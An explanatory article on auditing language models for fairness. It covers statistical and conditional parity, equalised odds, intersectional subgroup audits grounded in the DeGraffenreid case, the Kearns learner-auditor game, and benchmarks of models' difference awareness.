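# Conditional and intersectional fairness audits of language models

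## What a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit of a language model tests whether the model treats people differently according to characteristics such as race, gender or age. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Organisations can give them work that a clerk or an assessor used to do, such as reading applications or drafting letters of reference. The auditor runs many cases of this kind through the model and compares the outputs across groups of people.

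Suppose an employer uses a language model to shortlist job applicants. The model reads a job description and a résumé, and either recommends an interview or doesn't. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic for which unequal treatment is suspect, such as race, gender, age, caste, religion or disability. The *outcome* is what the auditor counts, in this case a place on the shortlist. The *group gap* is the difference in the outcome between two groups across all cases combined. If the model shortlists 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the group gap is 20 percentage points.

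The law sometimes requires little more than this. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to publish each group's selection rate as a fraction of the rate for the group selected most often. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity, and that only nineteen audits appeared in its first six months.

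### Two definitions of equal treatment

Whether a gap of 20 points is unfair depends on what equal treatment means. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's decision (1 for the shortlist, 0 for rejection) and $Y$ for the truth that the employer cares about, namely whether the applicant would do the job well. *Statistical parity*, which many papers call demographic parity, is the condition

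$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

where the bar reads "given that". In words, the model shortlists the same share of group $a$ as of group $b$, so the group gap is zero. US employment regulators apply a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most selected group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the legal test "statistical parity by another name", which is slightly too quick, since the rule tolerates a shortfall of up to a fifth. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, put it better when they describe parity as the stronger requirement. The shortlist above fails both: 40% is only two-thirds of 60%.

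But suppose that 100 men and 100 women applied, that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would do the job well, and that the model picked exactly those people. It made no mistakes and it still breaches statistical parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, hold this against parity as a definition. They also object that a model can satisfy parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Their alternative, *equalised odds*, compares like with like. Write $s_g(y)$ for the share of group $g$ that the model shortlists among applicants whose true outcome is $y$, in symbols $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=g,\, Y=y)$. The condition is then

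$$s_a(1) = s_b(1) \quad \text{and} \quad s_a(0) = s_b(0)$$

Equalised odds requires the model to shortlist the same share of each group among applicants who would do the job well (equal true positive rates) and among those who would not (equal false positive rates). The error-free model passes. A model that shortlists 50 of the 60 capable men, all 40 capable women and ten women who would do badly achieves perfect parity, with 50 men and 50 women. It fails equalised odds because it shortlists 83% of capable men and 100% of capable women.

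Equalised odds is hard to apply in hiring because it requires the outcome $Y$, here job performance. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and its records on the people it hired may reflect the prejudices of the managers who wrote them. Auditors therefore often compare applicants with the same measured qualifications instead, which is the idea behind conditional parity.

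### What language models do to the definitions

Both formulas presuppose a yes-or-no decision and a known group for each person. A language model may supply neither.

An auditor who reports a single group gap from a model's scores has already chosen a cut-off for selection, and that choice can change the result. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants, and women did better than men. When a 4 was enough, White applicants did better, and men and women did about equally well. At a cut-off of 3, there was hardly any gap by race or gender. The estimates at the top cut-off were imprecise, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

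Average scores can also be a poor guide to who gets selected when candidates are ranked, as when an employer has one interview slot for eight people. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested this with ten language models that scored résumés for four jobs. Each pool had one candidate from every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and a fixed number of places went to the top scorers. Across models and groups, the gap in average scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap in selection, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. A measure based on ranking had a correlation of 0.86. It takes all pairs of candidates from two groups and subtracts the share in which the model prefers one group from the share in which it prefers the other. The average gap worked well on a second task, essay grading (0.89). It probably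 did worse on résumés because those scores were bunched together with a few extreme values, and an extreme score can shift an average a lot without changing who is at the top. The ten models were small or are now old, but the same arithmetic would apply to any model with scores distributed this way.

Free text is even harder to audit because it has no selection rate. In one investigation that Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024) describe in *Fairness in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation that presented Kelly as warm and amiable and Joseph as a natural leader. To compare such letters, the auditor first has to define an outcome, such as the number of words about leadership or a person's rating of the tone. A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the two letters might have differed even if both had been about Kelly. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond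 Tokens* (2025) criticises existing comparisons of paired texts for ignoring this variation.

A prompt may state the applicant's identity, a name or pronoun may imply it, or the model may infer it from other details, such as a women's college, a turn of phrase or a first job in Lagos. Deleting the obvious cues does not prevent this inference. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which chatbots easily guessed personal characteristics from people's Reddit posts. Deleting cues can also remove useful information. In the paper's example, Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without the mention of Portugal, the reader can no longer tell that she probably went to Brazil.

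Anthis and colleagues go further and claim that no general-purpose model can be fair under these definitions, partly because such a model has no fixed population on which to check a condition like parity. A tool that shortlists candidates for one employer does have such a population, or something close to one. This roughly matches their own recommendation to tie evaluations to a particular use.

### Changing a name, or counting real cases

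Auditors have two basic ways to collect the comparisons. A *paired audit* gives the model inputs that are identical except for an identity cue, such as a name, and compares the outputs. An *observational audit* compares outcomes across real or sampled people without altering their cases.

The paired design is much older than language models. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces it to studies of the labour market. In the best known, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with matched fictitious applications under distinctively White or Black names and compared the callbacks. Software makes it easy to run many more of these comparisons. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) scored 24,024 paired postings per model on race alone, across 14 models.

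Gaebler and colleagues used both designs on the same 801 applicants, which makes the difference easy to see. Their comparison by cut-off, described above, was observational, and it left the cause open. If the model gave more women a 5, it might favour women, or the women in that pool might have been better teachers. So the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, changing names, pronouns and similar signs and nothing else. They also checked that the models read the cues as intended, which in most cases they did more than 90% of the time. Across eight models, the versions with female names scored moderately higher than those with male names, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored moderately higher than the White ones. Qualifications cannot explain that, because every set of eight had the same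 ones. (The models date from 2023 and 2024, and other audits of that period found bias in the opposite direction.)

The paired audit measures the effect of the cue in those documents under that prompt. It can miss disparities that arise in other ways. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that removes names and pronouns before the file reaches the model. A name-swapping audit would correctly find no effect, but the model could still rate people lower because of another feature correlated with race. They therefore call the method a conservative measure of disparate impact, the legal term for a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others.

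An audit that swaps names can miss racial disparities in hiring outcomes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest observational audit of hiring algorithms, covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used the same vendor, pymetrics. The vendor's tool scores how applicants play a set of online games and is not a language model. Overall, it recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and when the researchers tested positions individually, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the 772 positions with enough data to test. Those positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. A paired audit that swapped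 names would have found no effect, because the tool never reads a name.

Those figures describe an impact on real people, which a paired audit alone cannot do. They cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who reported their race, and they do not explain the disparity. More data of the same kind would not necessarily explain it either. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests which use only decisions, group membership and true outcomes cannot tell apart some situations with quite different causes, including some that most people would judge differently. Even a full account of the tool may not describe the results of the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) distinguishes a hiring tool's technical behaviour from the outcomes of the process around it, where recruiters may overrule the shortlist or never look past it.

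### The case of the women General Motors hired last

An auditor can use either design to compare men with women, and then Black applicants with White applicants, without ever examining Black women as a separate group. The concern that this leaves something out comes from American employment law, mostly from one lawsuit.

Five Black women sued General Motors and their union over layoffs at an assembly plant in St. Louis. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), found the facts largely undisputed. Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. Other women had made car seats and upholstery in the cushion room, but no Black women worked there. The company hired six Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut the workforce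 from 8,561 to 6,378 by laying off the most recently hired workers first, and every Black woman in the plant except the janitor lost her job.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule perpetuated past discrimination against Black women. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to hear the claim in that form. It said the plaintiffs could sue for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". On sex, the court held that General Motors had hired women for years, so the seniority system did not perpetuate any past exclusion of women. On race, it wanted the claim joined to another lawsuit against the company. It also feared the creation of many new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The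 appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court opinions, it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back.

*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) made the trial court's ruling famous. The court had counted the hiring of women as evidence against the sex discrimination claim, but those women were White, so their hiring record hid the exclusion of Black women. Crenshaw, a legal scholar, calls this way of thinking the single-axis framework. Under this framework, sex discrimination meant what happens to White women and race discrimination meant what happens to Black men, so the law protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. A footnote acknowledges that other courts had by then held that Black women were protected. Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at an intersection,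 which can hit a person standing in the middle from one direction or several at once. Black women may be treated as White women are, as Black men are, or in both ways combined, and sometimes they face discrimination "as Black women", which is not the sum of the other two. Auditors now call this last possibility an interaction.

Crenshaw's argument also has a statistical side. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, the courts let a Black woman use figures only on Black women, and the company employed too few of them for the figures to prove anything. An audit of a subgroup, the people who share a combination of attribute values, has the same problem when the subgroup is small.

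Computer scientists have mostly taken from Crenshaw the instruction to check subgroups, and some scholars think this leaves out too much. In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) argue that intersectionality is also a theory of power and social structure, with a commitment to changing them, and that fairness metrics omit this. They ask whether a Black woman whom a system has racially profiled would care about more equal error rates if she had little chance to contest the error. They build on Ovalle and colleagues' review of 30 papers, which found that most reduced intersectionality to optimising metrics. They also draw on the philosopher Youjin Kong, who argues that focusing on attributes such as race and gender distracts from racism and sexism and leaves the choice of subgroups arbitrary, and that parity does not address kinds of unfairness unrelated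 to distribution.

Much of this is right, and it limits what a good audit result can mean. Equal shortlisting rates for every subgroup would not give a rejected applicant a reason or a right of appeal, or settle whether the employer should be using the tool at all. Counting is still necessary, though. The plaintiffs in St. Louis needed separate figures for Black women to show what had happened to them, because a judge had already concluded from the figures for women in general that nothing had. Kong's point about arbitrary choice is the most relevant to how auditors work. It resembles the trial court's worry about permutations, but Kong would choose the subgroups by looking at who is oppressed, whereas the court declined to choose any.

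## Conditional parity: comparing groups under equal conditions

A woman who accuses a consulting firm of underpaying her because of her gender will usually compare her pay with that of men in the same position. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, use a similar case to show that by making this comparison, she accepts that the firm may treat people in other positions differently. A claim of discrimination therefore has to specify both the protected attribute and the differences that the decision-maker may take into account.

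*Conditional parity* puts this into a formula. Let $Z$ be the variable on which people have to match, such as their position or the job they applied for. As before, $A$ is the protected attribute and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's decision. Conditional parity holds if, for any two groups $a$ and $b$ and every value $z$,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\, Z=z) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b,\, Z=z)$$

If you already know $Z$, learning a person's group doesn't help you predict the decision. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it $\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Z$. The difference between the two sides of the equation is the *conditional gap* at $z$. Real samples almost never give a gap of exactly zero, so Ritov and colleagues also define a version that allows differences up to a chosen size.

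Both definitions of equal treatment from the previous section are special cases. If $Z$ has the same value for everyone, the condition does nothing and the formula becomes statistical parity. If $Z$ is the true outcome $Y$, the formula is equalised odds. (Multicalibration starts from the reverse comparison, between people with the same predicted score.)

The definition also applies to scores. If a model's scores have the same distribution in both groups at every value of $Z$, then any cut-off will produce equal selection rates at every value of $Z$. However, equal rates at one cut-off do not guarantee equal rates at another, as with GPT-3.5's ratings of teaching applicants.

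### Qualifications and identities as conditions

The variable $Z$ can be a qualification or another identity. The formula is the same in both cases, but the results mean different things.

When an auditor compares men and women with the same qualifications, the qualifications are a permitted reason for a difference. The employer may shortlist more licensed engineers than unlicensed ones, and the audit checks only whether the employer treats licensed men and licensed women alike. When the auditor instead measures the gender gap among Black applicants, race only defines the group being compared and is not a permitted reason for any difference.

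Suppose a model shortlists 60% of White men, 60% of White women, 30% of Black men and 30% of Black women. The gender gap is zero within each race, so the model satisfies conditional parity for gender given race, but it shortlists Black applicants at half the rate of White applicants. An auditor who conditions on an identity therefore also has to test for gaps in that identity, in this case by comparing races within each gender. An auditor can also condition on an identity and a qualification together, for example by measuring the gender gap among Black applicants who hold the licence.

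### Two shortlists

Equal totals and equal conditional rates are separate requirements, and a model can meet either one without the other.

Suppose an employer is filling two jobs. The model shortlists 60% of applicants for the first and 20% for the second, and within each job it shortlists men and women at the same rate. Most of the men apply for the first job and most of the women for the second.

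| | Men applying | Men shortlisted | Women applying | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Second job | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Total | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

The group gap is 24 points, and the conditional gap is zero for both jobs. Ritov and colleagues give the best-known real example. In autumn 1973, the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. When statisticians adjusted for department, they found a small bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

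The second shortlist has the opposite problem. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants for the same job, some with strong qualifications and some with weak ones.

| | A applying | A shortlisted | B applying | B shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 50 | 40 (80%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Weak applicants | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Total | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

Strong applicants from group B have a 60% chance of success, compared with 80% for equally strong applicants from group A, and weak applicants from B also do worse than weak applicants from A. An audit of the totals would still find perfect statistical parity, but only because group B has more strong applicants. Ritov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is rare in practice. Partial cancellation is enough to mislead an auditor by making a large disparity look small.

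A little algebra separates the two effects. Write $w_g(z)$ for the share of group $g$ that has the value $z$, and $r_g(z)$ for the rate at which the model shortlists those people. The group's total rate is the sum of $w_g(z)\,r_g(z)$ over all values of $z$. With bars for the average of the two groups, the group gap is

$$\sum_z \bar{w}(z)\,[r_a(z)-r_b(z)] \;+\; \sum_z \bar{r}(z)\,[w_a(z)-w_b(z)]$$

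The first sum comes from unequal treatment of matching applicants and the second from the different mix of applicants. For the two jobs, the first sum is zero, so the mix accounts for all 24 points. For the strong and weak applicants, unequal treatment contributes 16.5 points in favour of A and the mix contributes 16.5 points in favour of B.

An auditor who matches people on a dozen qualifications will soon have too few people with each combination to compare groups. The usual substitute is a regression that predicts the decision from the qualifications and the group, with the group's coefficient as the estimate of the conditional gap. The simplest version assumes that the gap is the same for everyone. If the language model favours men among strong applicants and women among weak ones, the single coefficient can be near zero.

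### How the law treats a justified gap

Lawyers were deciding which differences can excuse a disparity long before computer scientists wrote formulas for doing so. European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination, where a rule names the protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, expect automated systems to produce mostly the indirect kind. Once a claimant has made a convincing initial case, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, such as an employer. The defendant can then dispute that the rule caused the disparity, or concede this but argue that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means.

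The courts have no standard statistic for establishing an initial case of discrimination. Some have looked only at the people a rule disadvantaged. Wachter and colleagues object that this can miss discrimination, because a company may reject a broad mix of applicants but hire only White men. They prefer the approach in several European Court of Justice judgments, which compare the make-up of the disadvantaged and advantaged groups. Employers have also used figures on the advantaged group. In *Bilka*, a case about a pension scheme that excluded part-time workers, the company replied that women received 81.3% of its pensions but made up only 72% of its staff.

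They propose *conditional demographic disparity* as a standard measure. Among people who match on the legitimate factors, it compares the protected group's share of those who lost out with its share of those who benefited. There is a disparity if the group's share is larger among those who lost out. In the example of the two jobs, women are 60% of all rejected applicants (72 of 120) but 35% of those shortlisted (28 of 80), which is a disparity overall. It disappears within each job, because women are 20% of both the rejected and the shortlisted in the first and 80% of both in the second. In the example of strong and weak applicants, the disparity appears only after conditioning. Group B is half of the rejected and half of the shortlisted overall, but among strong applicants it makes up 76% of the rejected and 55% of the shortlisted. The measure is zero exactly when conditional parity holds.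 Its main advantage is that it presents the evidence in the form the Court already uses.

Wachter and colleagues want this figure used as a baseline in every case, but not to decide the outcome. EU law deliberately sets no threshold for an illegal disparity. Judges decide case by case who belongs in the comparison, how serious the harm is and whether the justification succeeds.

American law deals with justification in a similar order. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a plaintiff first shows that an employer's practice has a disparate impact on a protected group, and does not have to prove intent. The employer can then defend the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparate impact.

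A conditional gap of zero is only part of a defence. Suppose a fire department hires everyone who can lift 100 pounds. Men and women who can lift the weight are equally likely to be hired, so conditional parity holds automatically. The dispute is over whether firefighters need to be able to lift 100 pounds, which no one can determine from the hiring figures.

The federal government has largely stopped asking for such justifications. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules and to remove the theory from their regulations. The Justice Department issued a rule to that effect in December 2025. In June 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, were unconstitutional.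 The order did not change Title VII or the court precedents, so a rejected applicant can still sue over disparate impact.

### When the condition is itself suspect

Everything so far assumes that the auditor has chosen a reasonable condition. A bad choice can make any model pass. Ritov and colleagues describe American insurers that charged drivers more in mostly minority neighbourhoods and cited a higher risk of accidents there. In a segregated city, a postcode is a good proxy for race. An auditor who compares only drivers with the same postcode has excused the practice under investigation. In the extreme case, $Z$ includes everything that the model reads. The model then treats people with identical inputs identically, and the test can never fail. (A paired audit escapes this problem because it changes the identity cue itself.)

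A factor can be relevant to the decision and still reflect earlier discrimination. In the General Motors layoffs in St. Louis, for example, Black women fared no worse than other workers with the same hiring date. The company would therefore have passed a test of conditional parity given seniority, even though the hiring dates reflected the earlier exclusion of Black women.

Seniority in that plant was partly a consequence of race and gender. Conditioning on a consequence of identity can hide a gap or create one. In a hypothetical pool of 100 male and 100 female applicants, 50 of each would do the new job well. Their previous employers favoured men for promotion, so all 50 capable men and 25 of the other men reached a senior title, compared with 25 of the capable women and none of the other women. The table shows what two models would do with these applicants.

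| | Senior men | Senior women | Other men | Other women | All men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Model 1 shortlists senior titles | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| Model 2 shortlists capable people | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50% | 50% |

Model 1 passes on the old employers' bias in full, with a group gap of 50 points, but an auditor who conditions on title finds no gap. Model 2 makes no mistakes and shortlists equal shares of men and women. Conditioning on title now produces a gap of 33 points in favour of women at both levels (100% against 67% among senior applicants, and 33% against 0% among the rest). This gap appears because a woman needed more ability than a man to get the same title. An employer that adjusted Model 2 to remove it would reject capable women.

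An auditor can't determine from statistics alone which factors are legitimate, because that depends on how people came to have them and what the job requires. Wachter and colleagues leave the decision to judges and regulators because, they argue, only those institutions have the democratic legitimacy to make it. They also warn that developers who decide for themselves will tend to choose whatever suits them and then build that choice into code. Judges and regulators may disagree, however. In *EEOC v. Freeman*, the agency challenged an employer's use of criminal records and credit checks because minorities are more likely to have convictions and bad credit. In 2013 the judge called the agency's case "a theory in search of facts to support it" and ruled against it.

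An auditor can at least make the choice of conditions visible by publishing the group gap next to the conditional gap, with a reason for each condition. A reader who rejects seniority as an excuse can then see the gap without that condition. For Model 1, removing it would change the gap from zero to 50 points.

### When equal treatment gives the wrong answer

Conditional parity assumes that the protected attribute should make no difference between people who match on everything relevant. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that the attribute should sometimes make a difference. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews, so a model that treats the groups alike in these cases gets the law wrong. They also argue that some remarks do more harm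 when aimed at a group that already faces the stereotype, so that calling a Muslim a terrorist is worse than calling an atheist one. Equal treatment was the ideal in 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed.

The factual part of this objection is a problem for statistical parity, and for any audit that counts every change in a model's output as bias. It is much less of a problem for equalised odds, which only compares people with the same correct answer. If the correct answer is "yes" for a man and "no" for a woman, a model that answers correctly satisfies equalised odds.

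Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a case where statistical parity may penalise knowledge. In one older fairness test, a model predicts from a person's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and the predictions are scored by statistical parity. Across 53 models, rankings on this test correlated more strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, and the correlation with knowledge was negative. They suggest the likely reason is that models with more knowledge of real inequality make less equal predictions.

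Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to measure what they call difference awareness. Each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them the same. The right answer is one of the groups in half of the questions and equal treatment in the other half. Four sets are factual and cover religion by country, occupations, US law and asylum claims. The other four depend on values and ask which assumption or offensive phrase is more harmful, whether an occupation needs more Black or White workers, and who should avoid wearing, say, a war bonnet to a costume party. Many questions are rewordings of each other, and the legal set has only 66 distinct scenarios of each kind.

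There are two scores. Let $c$ be the number of questions on which the model correctly singles out a group, and $f$ the number on which it singles out a group when it should have treated them equally. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{c}{1000} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{c}{c+f}$$

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model identifies. CtxtAware falls when the model distinguishes between groups where it should not. Guessing scores one third on both. A model needs to do well on both, because one that always singles out the group that looks right would score well on DiffAware but not on CtxtAware.

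Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks, BBQ and DiscrimEval, but seldom passed 0.75 on the new DiffAware and CtxtAware scores. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware. When the researchers told three of the larger models to avoid bias, DiffAware fell in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither gender was.

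Newer models still have the problem in some cases. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 250 questions from each set, using 22 prompt formats. The table gives the lowest and highest DiffAware scores across those formats for the two commercial models.

| Question set | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
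| Religion by country | 20–30% | 24–29% |
| Occupations | 85–90% | 62–87% |
| US law | 75–79% | 81–86% |
| Asylum claims | 46–68% | 60–74% |
| Harmful assumptions | 14–40% | 51–64% |
| Offensive phrases | 26–55% | 34–58% |
| Affirmative action | 70–88% | 76–97% |
| Cultural appropriation | 47–61% | 68–85% |

Both models do fairly well on US law. Their scores on religion are worse than guessing, but this may reflect a lack of knowledge: one question is whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010. The scores on values are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 rarely rates one assumption as more harmful than another, and when it does, it is almost always right by the benchmark's standard (CtxtAware of 96–99%). Someone who thinks both assumptions are equally harmful would count the rest of its answers as right too. Wang and colleagues accept that people can dispute these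 values, and they advise users to pick the sets that suit their purpose and not to average them. The wide ranges across prompt formats are another reason for caution, since format has nothing to do with fairness.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four sets about values. After a model answered, they repeated the question in one of three versions, two of which added a request to avoid bias. On average, this lowered DiffAware in 33 of 40 combinations of model and set. GPT-5.6-Luna's score on affirmative action fell from 77% to 25%. The models could answer with only a single token, roughly one word, so they could not reason in writing first. The effect that Wang and colleagues found in 2024 therefore persists, at least when models must answer at once.

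They suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. To counter this, they first ask the model whether group membership matters, and only then ask for the answer. This raised GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware on affirmative action to 90% but lowered its accuracy over the whole set from 60% to 52%. In the first step, the model said group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, when it mattered in only half. Accuracy rose to 86% when the researchers supplied the correct answer to that step, so the model's main difficulty on this set was telling when a difference matters.

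Llama-3-8B, a small model, made the same mistake on a larger scale. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked it only whether each question called for recognising a difference between groups. It answered yes to 89% of the questions, when the correct figure was about 50%. Further training raised its overall accuracy from 39% to 69%, almost entirely because it learned when to treat groups the same, but its explanations got worse. Asked whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, the trained model correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. An audit that checked only the yes-or-no answers would have missed all such cases. Another round of training, on safer explanations, removed 73% of them.

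## Subgroup fairness: disparities that averages conceal

Suppose a language model screens equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and shortlists these shares of each:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women succeed at the same rate, and so do Black and White applicants, so an audit of gender alone or race alone would find no gap. But Black women succeed 40% of the time and Black men 60%, while White women succeed 60% of the time and White men 40%. The 20-point gender gap favours men among Black applicants and women among White applicants, so it cancels out in the totals.

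Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. In their example, a model accepts every Black man and every White woman and rejects everyone else, yet it accepts exactly half of each gender and half of each race. Such disparities can arise without anyone intending them, and the researchers found similar ones in models they trained on real data with standard methods.

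More often, averages understate a disparity without hiding it completely. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of three commercial face-analysis systems. The error rates were 20.8–34.7% for Black women, 0.7–12.0% for Black men, 1.7–7.1% for White women and at most 0.3% for White men. An average for all women, or for all Black people, would have combined the high error rate for Black women with a much lower one.

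### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues require approximate equality for a large collection of groups at once. For a group $g$, let $\alpha(g)$ be its share of the population and $\beta(g)$ the difference, ignoring the sign, between its shortlisting rate and the overall rate. A model meets the standard if

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G}$$

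where $\mathcal{G}$ is the collection of groups and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. Each cell of the table holds a quarter of the applicants and lies 10 points from the overall rate, so its weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. For men, women, Black applicants and White applicants, it is zero. A second version of the definition does the same with false positive rates, using only the people whose correct answer is "no".

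The collection can't include every possible set of people, because any model that makes mistakes would then be unfair to the set of people it made mistakes about. Kearns and colleagues therefore include only groups that a fairly simple rule about protected attributes can define, such as "Black and female and over 50".

The weight $\alpha(g)$ is there for a statistical reason. In a small group, a few lucky or unlucky cases can move the rate a long way, and multiplying by the group's share keeps that noise from dominating the audit. (It also has a serious cost, discussed below.)

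### Why the search is hard

An auditor with two attributes can calculate the rate for every combination of their values. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, so the auditor needs a way to find the groups with the worst rates without checking every combination.

One way to find such a group is to try to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the table, a rule that predicts success for Black men and rejection for everyone else is right 55% of the time, while no rule that uses only gender or only race does better than 50%. When half of all applicants succeed, a rule that predicts success for members of a favoured group and rejection for everyone else has an accuracy of exactly $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\alpha(g)\,\beta(g)$. A large weighted gap therefore makes the decisions predictable, and a rule with accuracy above 50% helps the auditor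 find a group with a gap.

Computer scientists call this prediction task *weak agnostic learning*. The learner gets a class of rules and some data. If any rule in the class predicts clearly better than chance, the learner has to find one that predicts at least somewhat better than chance. The task is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that a good rule exists. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a collection of groups is equivalent to weakly learning the matching class of rules, apart from small losses in accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve the learning problem on every dataset, even for simple classes such as "and" combinations of attributes, so no efficient audit can succeed on every dataset either.

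That hardness result applies to the worst case. On real data, everyday methods such as regression often solve learning problems that are hard in theory, and when they do, they also solve the audit. A search that finds no disparity is still hard to interpret, because the groups may be treated alike or the method may have missed a group that is treated differently.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

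Kearns and colleagues also used this search to train fairer models. They set up a game between two programs. The Learner chooses classifiers (models that answer yes or no) and wants few errors. The Auditor chooses groups and wants to expose gaps. The version they tested goes as follows:

1. The Learner starts with some classifier.
2. The Auditor takes the average behaviour of all the Learner's classifiers so far and looks for the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the Auditor attaches a penalty to that group.
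3. The Learner averages all the penalties so far and picks the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for thousands of rounds. The final product is a mixture that picks one of the accumulated classifiers at random for each new case.

The game is zero-sum because every penalty the Auditor imposes is a loss for the Learner. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its choice, and the mixture is close to the most accurate one that keeps every group within the tolerance. The proof assumes that both programs solve their learning problems perfectly at every step, which no one can guarantee. Even then, this version is certain to converge only as the number of rounds grows without bound. A more complex version that adds randomness gets close to equilibrium in a manageable number of rounds.

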